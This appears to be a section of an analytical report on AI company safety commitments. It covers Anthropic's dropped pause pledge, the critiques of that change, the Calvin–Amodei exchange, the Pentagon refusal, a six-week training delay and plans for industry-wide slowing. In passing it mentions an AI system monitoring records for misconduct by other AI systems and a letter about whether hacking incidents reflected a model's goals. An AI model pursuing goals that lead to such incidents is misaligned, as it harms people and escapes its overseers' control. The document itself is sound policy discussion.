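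Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals on which the company publicly grades itself. One is "moonshot" research into information security. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development, which an AI system would search for signs of misconduct by staff or other AI systems.

Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements for future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it begins with looser requirements and will tighten them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard, provided the cost is comparable. This promise puts a race to the top in writing, but it leaves out precautions that cost much more, which rivals are least likely to copy.

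### Anthropic's three reasons

The first reason Anthropic gives is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the test results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

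Anthropic's next reason was that governments had begun to prioritize competitiveness and growth, and safety had little traction at the federal level. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for persuading others.

Finally, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

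Even a company with no competitors would have found the thresholds ambiguous, so that part of the change corrected a flaw in the rule. But Anthropic already handled ambiguity by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it could not tell whether a model was dangerous. That approach stops working when the company cannot put the stricter safeguards in place, because the cautious choice is then to pause. A monopolist could pause for a year without falling behind, but Anthropic thought it would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research, so competition determined how it fixed the rule.

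The political reason has aged quickly. Seven months after Anthropic wrote it, the White House was signing safety commitments with AI companies.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the revision and had pushed for it for about a year. He says that he was mainly fixing design flaws, and that he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely.

In Karnofsky's experience, a public goal makes a company work harder if it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by chasing his own record than by chasing the world record. Resistance to jailbreaks was that kind of goal, but protection against government hackers was too ambitious, even though Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need it within two years. Staff could either try measures that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope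 the requirement never applied. Karnofsky also felt the pressure, described earlier, to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would force a pause.

He does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, so he thinks Anthropic lost little by admitting it. He also doubts that a lone pause would have alarmed anyone, because people would probably have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm while the evidence remained ambiguous. If Anthropic had waited until a model crossed the line before changing the rule, its rivals would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

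His strongest argument is about distorted risk assessment, since a company that hides a danger from itself is worse off than one that admits the danger and carries on. But this doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop its pause commitment entirely. It could have promised instead to stop for a limited time, say three months, if a model crossed a risk threshold. The company would then have had less to fear from crossing the threshold, and stopping would still have been possible.

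### Broken trust

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later saw it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

They still think something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic believed the danger was serious. A risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then defends going ahead would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the reports and the roadmap. If competitors are the problem, they argue, Anthropic should do more to get strong regulation. They say it could also have made easy promises that do not depend on anyone else, such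 as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's index used the phrase "moving goalpost", which describes the main complaint. A company that rewrites its standard just before it would have to comply cannot expect much credit for meeting the new one.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but thinks it broke promises that people had relied on. Some had joined or supported the company partly because they thought the policy was binding, and he cites employees who told outsiders that it was. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was more firmly committed. Mowshowitz notes that hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to follow a bad rule just because it had promised to.

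The lasting damage is probably that rivals will find Anthropic's next promise less believable. In the assurance game described earlier, a careful company's example works by making its rivals more confident that it will stay careful. After February, rivals had grounds to be less confident, however good Anthropic's reasons were.

### Calvin and Amodei compare lists

The argument resumed in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether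 and how to write the newest ideas, such as slowing the pace of AI, into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything a company wants, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a template. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

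Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things he thought did not fit Anthropic's image. Amodei answered him at length. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Calvin's evidence | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
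| Version 3.0 of the scaling policy; a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Changes that Anthropic needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed hacking incidents on a misconfiguration and not on the model's goals; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Things that Anthropic could have handled better |

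Amodei gives his own list of choices that had downsides for Anthropic. The company supported California's Senate Bill 53 when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It put strict biology filters on its models and delayed Mythos. It fought with the Pentagon, supported limits on chip exports and refused to sell to companies based in China. His list also includes a policy essay, the company's detailed reports on its models, and a recent gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He says these choices far outweigh Calvin's list.

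Mowshowitz agrees that they cost Anthropic a lot, but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced it to act in several cases. Nobody has estimated the value of most of the items, so adding up the two lists would not settle much.

The lists also cover different things. Amodei mostly names precautions that Anthropic chose to take at the time, while Calvin's strongest items (the scaling policy, the compliance framework and the draft bill) concern what Anthropic or other companies would have to do. A company can become more careful while committing itself to less, as Anthropic seems to have done with Mythos. In February, version 3.0 of the scaling policy removed the references to hacking abilities, and in April Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Outsiders may welcome such decisions, but they cannot rely on a company to keep making them when it has no obligation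 to.

Criticism did seem to influence Anthropic on one point. The leaked draft would have overridden significant parts of state law. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

### What refusing the Pentagon cost and earned

In the same month that it dropped the pause, Anthropic kept its limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that the senior Pentagon official Emil Michael attacked Anthropic again in late July, and described the company as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight.

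Besides the surge in app downloads, the refusal earned Anthropic some respect from its critics. Mowshowitz has more hope for stands a company takes now than for those it promises to take later. The refusal did not keep investors away. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, though it might have raised as much or more with the Pentagon's business.

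The refusal did little to influence rivals, since OpenAI quickly took the work. But it suggests that commitments are more likely to survive competition if they don't slow a company down. Anthropic lost revenue and influence by refusing a very powerful customer, but it could go on training models at full speed, which a pause would have prevented. The race model predicts that leaders will give up precautions that slow them down, and in February Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, which could have slowed it more than any other precaution.

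### Slowing down alone

Anthropic then slowed down a little. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not going well enough by January.

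The delay was one of several measures. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security, after moving dozens in previous months. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited internal use of one model while it ran more tests.

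This is evidence against the view that no leader will slow down alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but six weeks may be too short to count as extended. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

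METR's estimate helps put the delay in proportion. If Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, work that used to take 12 months now takes about six. A six-week delay would bring that to about seven and a half months, still much less than 12.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. A single day's trading has many causes, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish every precaution.

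Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines that AI might reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days.

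### Slowing down together

For anything longer, Anthropic relies on its rivals or the law. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading developers "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions". Amodei's September plan had three steps, but he committed Anthropic only to embedded evaluators. The other two steps, common limits within democracies and an agreement with authoritarian governments, required others to act.

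| Precaution | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants from others or from law |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Began in October 2026 | A requirement for every frontier company |
| Wait before a new model helps with capabilities research | 14 days | More than 60 days |
| Slower development | One delay of at least six weeks | A ban on training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety improves too |
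| Full pause | None | Only if several leading companies in several countries also stop |

Altman's statements went further than Amodei's. He told employees that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and hoped other companies would follow (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*). Three days after his pledge on evaluators, he wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He told Fortune that companies should put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a joint plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

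An agreement among companies is harder to reach than a pledge by one company. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that American companies can coordinate. The companies would also have to agree on what to limit. Altman described to his staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to get every frontier developer to accept the same one.

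Amodei's proposed ban closely resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February. Both would stop a company at a dangerous level of capability until its safeguards were adequate, but the ban would also stop its competitors. The waiting periods roughly show how far Anthropic will go when its competitors aren't bound by the same rule. It will wait 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the 60-plus days it thinks the law should require.
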